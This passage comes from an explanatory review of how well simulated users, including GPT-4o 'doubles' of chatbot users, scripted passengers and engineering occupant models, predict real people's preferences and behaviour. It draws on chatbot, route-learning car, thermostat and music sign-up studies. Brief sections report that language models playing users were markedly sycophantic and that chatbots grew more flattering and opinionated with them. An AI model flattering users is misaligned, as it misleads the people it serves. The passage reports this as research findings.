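Even a perfect double might not reach a tau of 1, because people are not fully consistent. The researchers turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the person had given directly in the same round. The average tau was 0.57. This self-consistency ceiling is a realistic target for predicting people's rankings. Participants gave both answers in one sitting, and the two would probably agree less if they were given weeks apart.

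| Source of the ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Correct favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Double in the chatting test | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Double in the reading test | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline here because some models were more popular than others. Based on people's estimated preferences between each pair of models, predicting the same order for everyone (individually fitted, pooled, generic, prompted) would give a tau of about 0.18 and be right about the favorite about 31% of the time. The doubles in the chatting test had a lower tau than this and were barely better at predicting the favorite. The doubles in the reading test did somewhat better, but they had the advantage of seeing the person's real conversations.

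The chatting test had produced the correct overall order, so a developer could have predicted individuals' rankings better from the average of all the doubles than from each person's own double.

The order in which the doubles saw the chatbots explains part of this. In the chatting test, they ranked the first-listed chatbot best 44.9% of the time and the last-listed one best 7.2%. People chose each position 23 to 29% of the time. The researchers shuffled the order, so this bias mostly cancels out over 1,855 rounds, but it can badly distort any single ranking.

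The doubles also scored replies higher for length, specificity and flattery, by about as much as people did. Replies from the models trained on ratings had more of all three, so the doubles could get the averages nearly right without capturing much about any particular person.

### Conversations that people would not have had

The doubles often discussed familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only people brought up topics such as abortion, Israel and Palestine, or events more recent than GPT-4o's training data. The doubles' conversations also resembled one another far more than people's did, especially when the theme was emotional wellbeing. A chatbot could therefore do well in every simulated conversation about distress without encountering many of the problems real people would raise.

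GPT-4o was also too agreeable, as it had been when playing customers in the τ-bench comparisons. On a 10-point scale for sycophancy, the doubles' messages averaged 3.4 and people's averaged 1.2. The chatbots were also more flattering and more opinionated with the doubles than with people.

The researchers then measured how flattery in one message related to flattery in the reply, using longer conversations with the two models trained on ratings. When a person's message scored one point higher for sycophancy, the chatbot's reply tended to score 0.15 points higher, whereas with a double the reply tended to score 0.08 points lower. The effects are small, but they go in opposite directions, so a test with these doubles could miss a chatbot and its user gradually encouraging each other's flattery.

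All these results come from GPT-4o given a simple description of each person. Kirk and colleagues chose this method because it is widely used, and they note that researchers have since developed more advanced simulators. Those might predict individuals better, but researchers would need to compare them with real people in the same way to find out.

### Training on invented users and testing on real ones

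Simulated users can also supply the preferences a system learns from. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on more than a million invented preferences. The model learned to use a few of a user's past choices between answers to write a new answer that suits that user.

For the task later tested with people, language models generated 1,500 fictional users of different ages, genders and continents, along with everyday questions such as what to do at the weekend. GPT-4o judged which of two answers each fictional user would prefer. In the human study, 50 people first chose between answers to nine questions, then compared the personalised model's answers to 11 new questions with those of a model without personalisation.

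Singh and colleagues report overall win rates of 87% with invented users and 70% with real people. These averages aren't directly comparable, because the 87% includes two kinds of task that the real people never tried. On the shared task, against the same generic model, the personalised model won 82.6% of the time with invented users and 68.2% with real people. Having the model first write a description of the user raised the figure for invented users to 90.3%.

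Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The personalised model beat that baseline by 32.6 percentage points with invented users, but by only 18.2 with real people. Training on invented preferences taught the model something that real people valued, but the test with invented users overestimated the benefit by nearly 80%.

The invented users had unusually clear preferences. If a user's description didn't settle which answer they would prefer, GPT-4o picked one at random and added a detail to the description to justify the choice. This reduced the judge's uncertainty from about the equivalent of a 66–34 split between two answers to the equivalent of a 97–3 split. The researchers also showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and discarded pairs where its choice changed. They did this in both training and evaluation, so the win rate with invented users leaves out many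 close calls.

Real people also have to choose when neither answer is clearly better. If they had chosen at random on 44% of the questions and otherwise behaved like the invented users, the win rate would have been 68.2%. That is a lot of random choices, so indecision probably explains only part of the gap. Some of the rest may come from real tastes that the invented users lacked. Answer length is unlikely to explain it, because the researchers kept the lengths similar.

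The human study also can't show how much of the 68.2% came from personalisation, because Singh and colleagues did not test people with a model trained on all the invented preferences together, with no information about the individual. That pooled model won 72.4% of the time with invented users. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the equivalent pooled model did almost as well as the individually fitted one.

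One result does suggest that individual information can help a great deal. Singh and colleagues also trained their method on the PRISM ratings and used it to predict which of two recorded replies a new person had preferred. It was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% for a model trained on pooled preferences. This is hard to reconcile with the tiny benefit that Kirk and colleagues found using ratings from the same collection. The two teams used different methods, and Singh and colleagues' model only had to pick the better of two existing replies, whereas Kirk and colleagues' model had to write a reply that the person would like better.

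## User studies in which people bring their own preferences

People in the chatbot experiments judged text, but Zhang and colleagues asked 20 people to judge a simulated self-driving car by their own preferences. The car used much the same method to learn from complaints as the delivery robot, which Li and colleagues had tested only with predefined preferences.

The participants, all from a university campus, watched a sample video of different roads and then gave weights to efficiency (a short trip), road condition and aesthetic appeal (greenery and quiet). The car started with equal weights of about 0.333 on each criterion for every passenger, rather than the weights they had given, and had to learn their preferences from complaints.

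Each participant went through three maps with four routes each, and did the same things on every map:

1. They watched a video of the route that the car recommended.
2. They could complain that they disliked the road or that it was too noisy, too bumpy or too long.
3. They rated the route from 1 to 5, then watched and rated the other three.

The car updated its weights before the next map. After the last map, participants stated their own weights again.

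| Map | Complaints | Ranked the recommended route first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 people | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 people | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 19 people | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 33 complaints come to fewer than two per person, which fits the finding with scripted users that a few complaints are usually enough. But the car had an easier starting point than the delivery robot because it began with equal weights, which are a compromise between all possible passengers. Some of the robot's starting weights were close to the opposite of what its user wanted.

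### Why the recommendations improved

On the first map, the car's recommended route had an average rank of (4 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 10 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 20 = 2.5, the same as the expected rank from picking one of the four routes at random. The average improved to 1.4 on the second map and 1.05 on the third.

Learning from complaints is the most likely reason, but the study had no comparison group whose car kept its original, equal weights. The three maps were different, so equal weights might also have picked a popular route on the third one. Zhang and colleagues collected ratings for every route on every map, so they could check how the equal-weights route did and whether one route pleased nearly everybody. If one did, fitting the car to the individual would add little, as it did with Kirk and colleagues' chatbots.

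The fall in complaints is weaker evidence than the rankings. On the first map, participants had seen only the sample video and the recommended route when they decided whether to complain. By the second map, they had watched four complete drives and knew how rough the alternatives could be, so they may have become more tolerant.

Expectations could also have helped. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, in which participants solved word puzzles and sometimes falsely believed that an adaptive AI was supporting them. The belief raised their expectations of their own performance, and the effect lasted after they had finished the puzzles. In the route study, all 20 participants agreed, 12 of them strongly, that the recommendations increasingly satisfied them. People who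 have just watched a car respond to their complaints are likely to agree with that statement.

### A similarity score that starts high

Zhang and colleagues also compared the car's weights with those participants stated at the end, using cosine similarity, the same measure as in the delivery-robot experiment. The median was 0.926 before any complaints, and 0.982, 0.988 and 0.990 after the three maps.

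A starting score of 0.926 makes equal weights look nearly right, but most sets of weights score high against equal ones. For the passenger in the first section, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the calculation is:

similarity = (0.5 × ⅓ + 0.3 × ⅓ + 0.2 × ⅓) / (√(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) × √(3 × (⅓)²)) = 0.333 / (0.616 × 0.577) ≈ 0.937

Even a passenger who cares about only one quality scores 0.577, the lowest possible score with three weights. If we drew weights uniformly at random, half of the combinations would score above 0.84.

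Zhang and colleagues explain the high starting score by people's tendency to spread their weights evenly. This explanation has some support, since half of the participants scored at least 0.926, while only about a fifth of random weights would. But a car with that score chose routes no better than chance on the first map, so a high similarity is weak evidence that passengers will like the route.

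Angles show the learning more clearly. The median angle between the car's weights and the participant's fell from about 22 degrees to 8, and most of the change came after the first map.

### Passengers who changed their minds

The final weights are also a questionable standard, because participants stated them after watching 12 drives and making their complaints. Someone who had complained about noise might report caring a lot about quiet partly because they remembered complaining. If so, the car's weights and the person's would agree because both came from the same complaints.

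Only 7 of the 20 participants stated identical weights before and after the drives. Five participants had a similarity below 0.9 between their two statements, including one below 0.5. A similarity that low requires a large change, such as moving from weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which gives 0.48. The participant with the lowest similarity explained in an interview that they had disliked long routes until the videos showed them how unpleasant noise and bumps could be.

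This is probably the study's most important result. To script these passengers, a researcher would have to choose one set of weights as the true one, and the choice would matter for a quarter of them. The result also fits research on how people construct preferences as they go. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, because people rarely give exactly the same numbers when they state their preferences twice, and the study had no control group that stated its weights twice without watching the drives.

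The changes in weights rarely changed the route. On the third map, the weights that participants stated at the start would have selected the same route as the car's learned weights for 17 of the 20. Of the other three, one was equally happy with both routes, one preferred the route from the learned weights, and one complained about the route from their stated weights. At most two participants therefore got a better route because the car learned from their complaints than they would have got from their stated weights.

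Zhang and colleagues cite these three cases as evidence that people's stated preferences can be unreliable. That's a fair reading, but a short questionnaire would have done nearly as well on this map. Complaints may be more useful over months, because the car can keep learning from them as a passenger's tastes change, without the passenger having to repeat the questionnaire. The map was also a coarse test because it had only four routes. A real city has far more, which would make it easier to tell different weights apart.

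### Checking what a simulation assumes about people

A small study can show that real people lack a trait that simulated users were given. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) presents a method for passengers who have two sets of preference weights and switch between them depending on how other cars behave. For instance, a passenger might want the car to drive more aggressively after another car cuts in. In simulation, the method recovered both sets of weights because the simulated users had two.

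Bıyık then tried the method on 10 people. They watched a short simulated drive, chose how it should continue, and then chose again from where their first choice ended. After the method learned two sets of weights for each person, participants watched new drives and rated on a seven-point scale whether they would like to ride in the car. They gave the highest ratings to drives planned with their learned weights and the lowest to drives planned with random weights.

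But each person's two sets of weights were almost the same. The average scores calculated from them for a large collection of drives differed by only 6 to 12%, and people's ratings did not clearly depend on the mood they were supposed to be in. Bıyık calls the result inconclusive and suggests that the simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anybody angry or frustrated. The method also started everyone from the same previously learned estimate, which could have made the weights more alike. Either way, the method's success in simulation was not evidence that passengers have two moods.

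Instructions can also hide differences between people. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), 10 people each answered 150 questions about simulated driving, and the researchers noticed a few differences in the resulting driving styles. They had told everyone that the goal was safe and efficient driving. With an instruction like that, participants are partly acting out a goal they were given, not just expressing their own preferences.

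Saracay and colleagues used their study of 25 sweater shoppers to improve a simulation. Economists have usually sorted product features into fixed classes: those that buyers can judge in advance, those they can judge only after seeing examples, and those that need an explanation. In the study, gender was the only feature that fell into the same class for every participant. For example, one person could say at once which neckline they wanted, while another had to see some first. The team therefore gave each simulated shopper its own mixture of features, based on a real customer's purchases.

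The shopper study counted any written answer after the examples as a preference that the person had formed. It had no comparison group that was asked the same question twice without examples, so some participants may have made up an answer when pressed. The study also covered only the questions an agent might ask, so it can't show whether people would have liked the sweaters an agent recommended.

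### Fairer comparisons

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used side-by-side choices because participants' true preference weights were unknown. Ten participants each taught a driving program by two methods, giving 20 answers for each method. They then chose between the two resulting drives in 10 new situations.

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), 22 people tried a new learning method and two older ones in random order, without knowing which was which. The route study could have done the same by showing passengers the adaptive car's choice and the equal-weights choice without labels.

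*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did include a group without adaptation. The researchers used conversations with 1,000 simulated people to train an assistant that offers help unprompted, then tested it on 34 real people. The tests used storyboards, which are short illustrated scenes of everyday life.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three assistants: one with fixed preferences based on the average user, one that adapted after each round of feedback, and one that adapted after every other round. To avoid raising expectations, they described all three as "pre-configured assistant personalities". After 10 scenes, the adaptive assistant had higher average ratings than the fixed one on all five final questions, including trust, comfort and overall satisfaction. Because each group had only about 11 people, Xuan and colleagues treat the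 result as describing these participants, not as proving a general effect.

In kinds of situation that the assistant had not trained on, simulated users had rated its help almost the same with and without adaptation, a difference of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. This doesn't directly contradict the results from real people, because the questions were different. Several people with the fixed assistant noticed that their ratings changed nothing, and people with the adaptive one often mentioned that it used their earlier feedback. People may value an assistant that visibly responds to them, and a test that scores each reply separately would not measure this.

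The simulated results also depended heavily on which language model played the user. The assistant's decisions about when to speak up matched the user's wishes 87.5% of the time with GPT-4.1, 54.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40.4% with Llama 3.1 70B.

Before trying the assistants, the same 34 people compared pairs of replies, one from a personalised assistant and one from an assistant without personalisation, and chose the personalised reply 62% of the time. However, Xuan and colleagues had fitted those replies to simulated people the participants knew nothing about. The result therefore shows that the replies seemed better in general, perhaps because they interrupted less or asked before acting, but not that they suited the person choosing.

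### From the screen to the road

The passengers in the route study could see the bumps but not feel them. The drives were also so short that choosing the scenic road added less than a minute. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have distorted how much participants cared about efficiency. A commuter who has to be at work by nine might care far more about efficiency.

Researchers have often compared driving simulators with real roads, though mostly for drivers rather than passengers. *Beyond Basics* explains the two standards they use. A simulator has absolute validity if drivers behave the same in it as on the road, and relative validity if a change has a similar effect in both. Suppose drivers always wander more in the simulator, but alcohol increases the wandering by a similar amount in both. The simulator then has only relative validity, which is enough to show that alcohol is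 a problem.

*Systematic review driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 direct comparisons. The simulators met one of these standards in about half of the studies, and the results were not valid in a third.

A simulator can also be accurate on one measure and misleading on another. *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* describes an experiment in which people drove after taking a placebo or dronabinol, a form of the main active substance in cannabis.

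| Measure | Where | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering within the lane | Road | 19.6 cm | 21.0 cm | 22.1 cm |
| | Simulator | 20.3 cm | 21.1 cm | 23.3 cm |
| Delay in reacting to the car ahead | Road | 2.75 s | 3.70 s | 3.20 s |
| | Simulator | 2.29 s | 2.41 s | 2.73 s |

The simulator reproduced the wandering well. But drivers reacted faster in it than on the road at every dose, so anyone who relied on it would underestimate the delay.

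Predicting how an individual driver will perform is even harder. *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* (2020) found little relation between the errors people made in a simulator and the errors an expert assessor saw them make on the road, even though the simulators had met both standards when compared with each other.

This evidence concerns steering and reaction times, so it applies only loosely to a passenger choosing a route. It suggests that developers should check each quality of a route separately. People can probably judge scenery fairly well from a video, but to learn how much they mind a bumpy road, developers should have a few people ride on one.

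### Novelty and repeated use

People often react differently to a machine once they are used to it. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a robot tried to get people to stand up and move during breaks. Fewer of them stood up immediately in the second session than in the first, and they were active for less time. The novelty may have worn off, or people may no longer have felt obliged to be polite to the robot.

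A comparison group can help separate the effect of novelty from the effect of a design. In *Social Robots in Applied Settings*, students who had three sessions with a robot tutor gave most of their highest ratings in the first session and many of their lowest in the second. The pattern was the same in both versions of the experiment, so the researchers could still compare the two fairly. With only one version, they might have attributed the decline to the tutor.

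Novelty doesn't always fade in this way. In *Creating a Robot Coach for Mindfulness and Wellbeing* (2020), ratings of a robot mindfulness coach did not fall over time, and ratings of its movement and conversation rose. However, a human coach was controlling the robot remotely. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), families generally used their robot less as the novelty wore off, but kept up its core activities better than extras such as jokes and dances.

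Surveys may not reveal the problem. *Social robots in the wild and the novelty effect* reports that a robot meant for wine buyers mostly attracted people who had no intention of buying wine, and that their behavior suggested a very different opinion of the robot than the completed surveys did.

Novelty usually makes the first encounter look better than later ones, so it can't easily explain why passengers in the route study preferred the later recommendations. But the study lasted only one session. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) tested methods that assume a person will always respond to a robot's actions in the same way. These methods worked for a handful of interactions, then failed as people adapted to the robot. A short study could miss this kind of failure, even with real participants, if its system assumes that people behave like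 a scripted user.

*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) notes that most evaluations of navigation aids last only a few hours. In its own study, blind participants had three sessions with a guide robot over three weeks.

### What 20 people can reveal

All of these studies have few participants, so they offer limited evidence about customers in general. If 19 of 20 people rank a route first, the true share among similar people could plausibly be from about 75% to almost 100%. A fault that affects one person in 20 has a 36% chance of not appearing in a study of 20 people, and a 60% chance of not appearing in a study of 10.

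Scripted users can search for rare faults far more thoroughly than a short user study can, but a study can reveal behavior that nobody scripted, such as a passenger who stops minding long routes after seeing the short ones. It can also show whether people like the result, which comparing two sets of preference weights can't. Neither method tests whether people would still like it after a month of commuting, with their own time at stake.

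Developers can use findings from user studies to improve the simulation. For example, they could script passengers whose weights change after the first map as much as those of Zhang and colleagues' participants did, then test whether the car adapts. Twenty volunteers would be enough to suggest realistic changes, which the scripted passengers could then repeat on thousands of maps.

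## Field experiments in homes and on live services

A smart thermostat's decisions affect a household's daily comfort and its energy bill. Researchers have been able to check laboratory forecasts for these devices against randomised trials in homes because the devices are cheap and meters record energy use.

### What engineers forecast

In the simplest models, engineers simulate the same house twice, first with a smart thermostat programmed as well as possible to save energy, then with an ordinary thermostat that holds one temperature day and night. The forecast saving is the difference in energy use between the two simulations. The simulated occupant is scripted to accept every setting.

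In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) argue that both simulations are unrealistic. People override smart thermostats, and people with ordinary ones often turn the heating down at bedtime. Ignoring either behaviour makes the saving look bigger.

The manufacturer Ecobee advertised savings of up to 23% on heating and cooling costs, compared with keeping a home at a constant temperature. Californian energy companies and regulators used more cautious forecasts, based mainly on simulations and surveys. For the homes that Brandon and colleagues studied, these forecasts implied savings of 1.3% of total electricity use and 4.0% of total gas use.

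### The trial in 1,385 Californian homes

The researchers used data from homeowners who had signed up at shopping malls, markets and festivals in 2012 and early 2013. Half of the homeowners, chosen at random, were offered a free Honeywell thermostat with professional installation. The owner sets a schedule and can change the temperature from a phone. The thermostat learns how quickly the house warms and cools, and shows how the owner's settings compare with those of similar households. It adapts less than a Nest, which builds the schedule itself.

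Over 18 months, meters recorded more than 16 million hourly electricity readings and almost 700,000 daily gas readings. Only 73% of the homes that were offered a thermostat got one, because some owners declined and some installations failed. Researchers estimate the effect in homes that got one by essentially dividing the difference in energy use between the two groups by that share. If the homes that were offered a thermostat had used 1% less energy, the estimated saving in homes that got one would be 1 / 0.73, or about 1.4%.

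| | Forecast change | Measured change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −1.3% | −0.1% | −3.9% to +3.7% |
| Gas | −4.0% | +1.7% | −2.2% to +5.6% |

The intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors, rule out the gas forecast but not the electricity forecast, because a saving of 1.3% is too small for this trial to detect. Brandon and colleagues write that their most detailed analysis also rejects the electricity forecast, but the standard error they report is too large to support that claim.

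### What people did with the thermostats

To find out why the savings were missing, the researchers examined almost four million events from 372 of the thermostats. The log didn't label overrides, so the researchers inferred which changes were overrides from their timing. Scheduled changes happen in the first few seconds of a minute, while people press buttons at any point in the minute.

Nearly everyone programmed a schedule, usually on the first day, and most schedules were sensible. The average scheduled temperature was about 64°F (18°C) for heating and 79°F (26°C) for cooling, which was close to the US government's recommended settings or would use less energy. But people overrode the schedule an average of 1.7 times a day, usually to a setting that used more energy. Their heating overrides averaged 67°F.

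The schedule is like people's answers to a preference questionnaire, and the overrides like their complaints once they are uncomfortable. The engineers had in effect set the occupant's preference weights to 1 for saving energy and 0 for comfort.

Brandon and colleagues then compared gas use in different kinds of Northern Californian home with use in homes that had not been offered a thermostat:

| Homes offered a thermostat | Difference in gas use |
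|---|---|
| Half with the most scheduled temperature changes | −8% |
| Tenth with the most scheduled changes | −19% |
| Half with the fewest overrides | −3%, which could be chance |
| Tenth with the most overrides | +32% |
| No usable log | +12% |

The homes that scheduled the most changes saved about as much as manufacturers had promised. But the groups were based on how people chose to behave, so the differences may reflect the kind of household rather than the device. For example, 143 of the 179 homes in the last row never got the thermostat, so the device can't explain most of that 12%.

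Overrides are therefore a plausible explanation for the missing savings, but this trial doesn't prove it. If overrides alone were responsible, the homes with few of them should have saved clearly more than 3%. Part of the error may come from the baseline, since nobody recorded how the other homes used their old thermostats.

The trial also can't show whether the thermostat was good for its owners. Someone who turns up the heating from bed on a cold morning uses more gas but may think the comfort is worth it.

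### Empty rooms in three residence halls

A forecast can also fail because of where people are, even if nobody touches the controls. In *Do Occupancy-Responsive Learning Thermostats Save Energy?*, Pritoni, Woolley and Modera (2016) studied three university residence halls in Davis, California, each with 110 bedrooms. Each bedroom had a motion sensor, and when it detected that the room was empty, the thermostat let the temperature drift. The thermostat learned how far it could let the temperature drift and still restore the chosen setting soon after the students came back.

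The researchers switched these features on and off in alternate weeks for 13 months, so each building served as its own comparison. An engineering consultant had already forecast the savings in order to qualify for a rebate.

| | Forecast saving | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling, term time | 15–32% | 2.9–9.8% |
| Heating, term time | 22–49% | 5.8–7.9% |
| Cooling, summer break | 13–14% | 20.7–29.0% |

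On a typical day in term, 30 to 40% of the rooms were empty, and their heating and cooling units hardly ran. The temperature in those rooms still barely changed, most likely because heat flowed through the walls from occupied rooms and corridors. The neighbours' units then had to do the extra work.

The consultant's model had grouped all the empty rooms into one zone, where they could drift together. This was more accurate in summer, when at most 21% of the rooms were occupied, and the savings then exceeded the forecast. A simulation can therefore have the right number of people at home and still produce inaccurate results if it places them in the wrong rooms.

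### Trials that found savings

Other field studies have found that smart thermostats save energy. *Evaluating the Nest Learning Thermostat* (Park, 2017) combined three studies in Britain and estimated that the thermostat saved 6 to 7% of the gas used for heating, plus or minus 5.1 percentage points. Nest commissioned the work from the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Only one of the three studies, with 276 homes, assigned thermostats at random.

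Park's estimate equals a saving of 4.5 to 5% of all household gas, plus or minus 4.2 percentage points. The true saving could therefore be below 1%, and the Californian results allow for a saving of up to 2.2%. A small saving would fit both studies, even though they seem to contradict each other.

Park also describes how assuming a fixed occupant can make a forecast of energy savings too low. The British government's standard model of home energy use assumes that every household needs a set amount of heat for a set number of hours. Such a model doesn't count the gas a thermostat saves by heating an empty house less.

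The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Energy Savings Competition (SENS)* (2023) includes a randomised trial of a thermostat that also showed people what an extra degree of warmth would cost. Gas use fell by 5.0% (± 3.9) across all the homes assigned to get one, and by an estimated 14% (± 10.9) in the homes that actually got one. That range doesn't overlap with the Californian one. The cost display may explain the difference, since interviews suggested it helped people cut their heating hours. But the trial reached only a quarter of its planned sample, and small trials that find a clear effect tend to exaggerate it.

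The clearest savings come from a narrower task, cooling homes less when electricity is expensive. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) tested a feature that does this automatically in Ontario, where electricity costs more at busy times. The study covered 2,133 homes that already had Ecobee thermostats. A randomly chosen group of owners received messages encouraging them to switch the feature on.

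In homes that switched the feature on because of the messages, air conditioners ran for 7.3 fewer minutes per hour at peak times, a reduction of 88%. The saving almost disappeared in the hours when people overrode the feature, but overrides were uncommon, and only 7% of enrolled households later turned it off.

The feature probably provoked few overrides because it caused little discomfort. On average, it moved occupied homes only about 0.2°F further from the temperature people preferred, and homes that were usually empty by day had nobody there to feel the change. The saving was also modest, at 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day. Blonz and colleagues estimated it from running time because they had no electricity bills. This method is safer in a house with one air conditioner than in a residence hall, where neighbours' units can run more when one unit runs less.

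Households can use much less electricity at peak times while their total use barely changes. In *Empowering Consumers Through Data and Smart Technology*, a randomised trial of smart thermostats with time-of-use prices, households cut their peak-time use by up to 48% but moved much of it to other hours. Even in the Californian trial, homes with the thermostat used 4.0% less electricity on the 18 days when the energy company asked customers to cut back, though alerts from the grid operator had no clear effect.

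The results differ partly because researchers asked different questions. An automatic adjustment during a few hours when electricity is expensive can save a lot of electricity in those hours, while a thermostat that mainly makes the temperature easier to change may save nothing over a year. Developers can't apply one design's override rate to another, because the rate depends on how much discomfort the design causes.

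### A simulator built from real users

Live tests are slow and can annoy customers, so Google built a simulator to replace some live tests of the YouTube Music sign-up process. New users see a scrolling list of artists and pick the ones they like. The list changes with each choice, and the system uses the choices to recommend music. Each person signs up only once, so Google can't repeat the process if the list is bad.

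In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) built their simulated users from the records of people who had signed up and then used the service for several weeks. They treated the artists each person later played most as that person's true tastes. The simulator consists of two neural networks trained on these records.

The first part invents a new user. It draws a country and a type of device, then a favourite artist, then a second one that fits with the first, and so on:

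P(user) = P(c) × P(a₁ | c) × P(a₂ | c, a₁) × P(a₃ | c, a₁, a₂) × …

Here c is the country and device, a₁ is the person's most-played artist, and each P(… | …) is the probability of what is left of the bar given what is right of it. A simulated user who likes a folk singer is therefore likely to have other tastes common among folk listeners.

The second part simulates the sign-up. For each artist on the list, it uses the user's tastes and actions so far to predict whether they would select the artist and whether they would continue or stop.

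A hand-written script for simulated users would need a feedback rule, such as selecting every artist similar enough to the user's favourites. Hsu and colleagues instead learned the rule from what people did, including how often they skip artists they might enjoy and when they lose patience. They also ran the simulated users through the real YouTube Music software. They still gave each simulated user fixed tastes, and these "true" tastes are not entirely independent of the system, because early recommendations influence what people play. The researchers expected this influence to fade over the weeks as people searched for music themselves.

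### How well its forecasts matched

The first test was a new way of choosing artists, which favoured those the user was likely to select. The researchers had trained the simulator only on records from the old method. They compared its forecast with a live experiment and with the results after launch:

| | Users | Change in artists selected | Change in artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.8% (−5.1 to +3.0) | −1.3% (−3.6 to +1.1) |
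| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.4% (−0.1 to +2.8) | −1.0% (−1.7 to −0.3) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.2% (0.0 to +2.4) | −0.8% (−1.2 to −0.4) |

The simulation came closer to the launch results than the live experiment did. In a shorter paper with the same title, Mladenov, Pine and colleagues (2024) write that the simulator is sometimes more reliable than live experiments because it can run at a larger scale.

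That is possible, but the widths of the intervals don't show it. A live experiment's interval covers the uncertainty from testing a limited number of real people, while the simulation's covers only the random draw of simulated users. Google could make the simulation's interval as narrow as it liked by running more of them. If the simulated users were all slightly too patient, the forecast would be wrong even with a narrow interval.

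The researchers also tested whether the simulator could rank designs. They took three versions of another method, which differed in how much weight they gave to covering a wide range of music, and measured how each changed the number of artists selected compared with the version already in use:

| Weight on variety | Simulation | Large live test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.1% (± 3.4) | −0.1% (± 1.9) |
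| 0.05 | +0.8% (± 3.2) | +0.8% (± 1.2) |
| 0.2 | +2.4% (± 3.3) | +0.8% (± 2.0) |

The simulation ranked the three designs in the same order as the large live test. When the researchers split the live data into three periods to imitate smaller experiments, each period gave a different order, and only one matched the full test. But the simulation's match is weak evidence for the simulator, because a random guess would get the order right one time in six. The top two designs were also only 0.04 points apart in the live test, so the true order is unknown.

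A more useful result came from using the simulator to choose among three new prediction models. It forecast that the chosen model would raise the rate at which people selected artists by 1.2%, and a live experiment then found a gain of 2.1% (0.2 to 3.9). The researchers did not report live results for the other two models, so their results don't show whether the chosen one was the best.

Hsu and colleagues expect such forecasts to hold only if the records contain varied behavior and the new design isn't radically different from earlier ones. The test also measured how many artists people selected during sign-up, which is easier to predict than whether they enjoyed the music a month later.

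### When stored records rank systems wrongly

A simpler way to test a recommender offline is to replay stored records and count how often it suggests what people went on to choose. This can rank recommenders in the wrong order. In *Offline and Online Evaluation of News Recommender Systems at swissinfo.ch*, Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) compared several recommenders on a Swiss news site. Recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy in the stored records but the worst with live readers. A method that adapted to each reader during the visit raised the click-through rate by up to 35%.

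This is probably because readers find popular stories without help. A recommender that suggests them gets credit in the records for clicks that would have happened anyway. Unlike stored records, Google's simulator can respond to a list that no real user has seen.

### Laboratory and field results in general

Economists and psychologists have argued for years about how often laboratory findings hold elsewhere. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007), Steven Levitt and John List, one of the economists behind the Californian thermostat study, argued that people may behave differently in a laboratory because researchers are watching, the stakes are often small, the setting is unfamiliar and the participants chose to take part. These doubts also apply to user studies of adaptive systems.

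In his reply, *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2011), Colin Camerer found no replicated evidence that laboratory results in economics fail to generalise when researchers deliberately match the laboratory closely to the field. That condition is important here because an engineering model in which nobody ever touches the thermostat does not closely match a home.

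In *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012), Gregory Mitchell gathered 217 comparisons of laboratory and field results in psychology from 82 meta-analyses, which pool earlier studies. Laboratory and field results had a correlation of 0.89 in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, but only 0.53 in social psychology. In about 14% of the comparisons, the effect changed direction outside the laboratory. Large laboratory effects held up more reliably than small ones.

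Developers can use such averages as a starting guess. If one design beats another by a wide margin in a user study, it will probably also do better in people's homes, but a narrow lead is less reliable. Both sides of Mitchell's comparison involved real people, so his figures are of little help in judging tests in which a program simulates the user. A correlation also doesn't show whether a forecast gets the size of a saving right.

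An average over hundreds of psychological effects also doesn't show what will go wrong with a particular device. In 2012, no one could have used it to predict that Californians would override their thermostats 1.7 times a day, though a few weeks of records from a few dozen homes would probably have shown this.

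## Records from systems in everyday use

Brandon and colleagues could count thermostat overrides because each one required a button press. But many reactions to an adaptive system leave no record, and those that do can have several causes.

| Record | Obvious reading | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The user overrides the system | The system misjudged what they wanted | Their plans changed, or they were trying out the controls |
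| A feature is off | The user dislikes it | It was off when they bought the product |
| Few complaints | Users are satisfied | They missed the fault, gave up complaining or left |
| High ratings | The system served users well | It flattered them, or mainly happy users gave ratings |
| Frequent return visits | Users value the system | They return out of habit or have no alternative |

### Complaints, approval and silence

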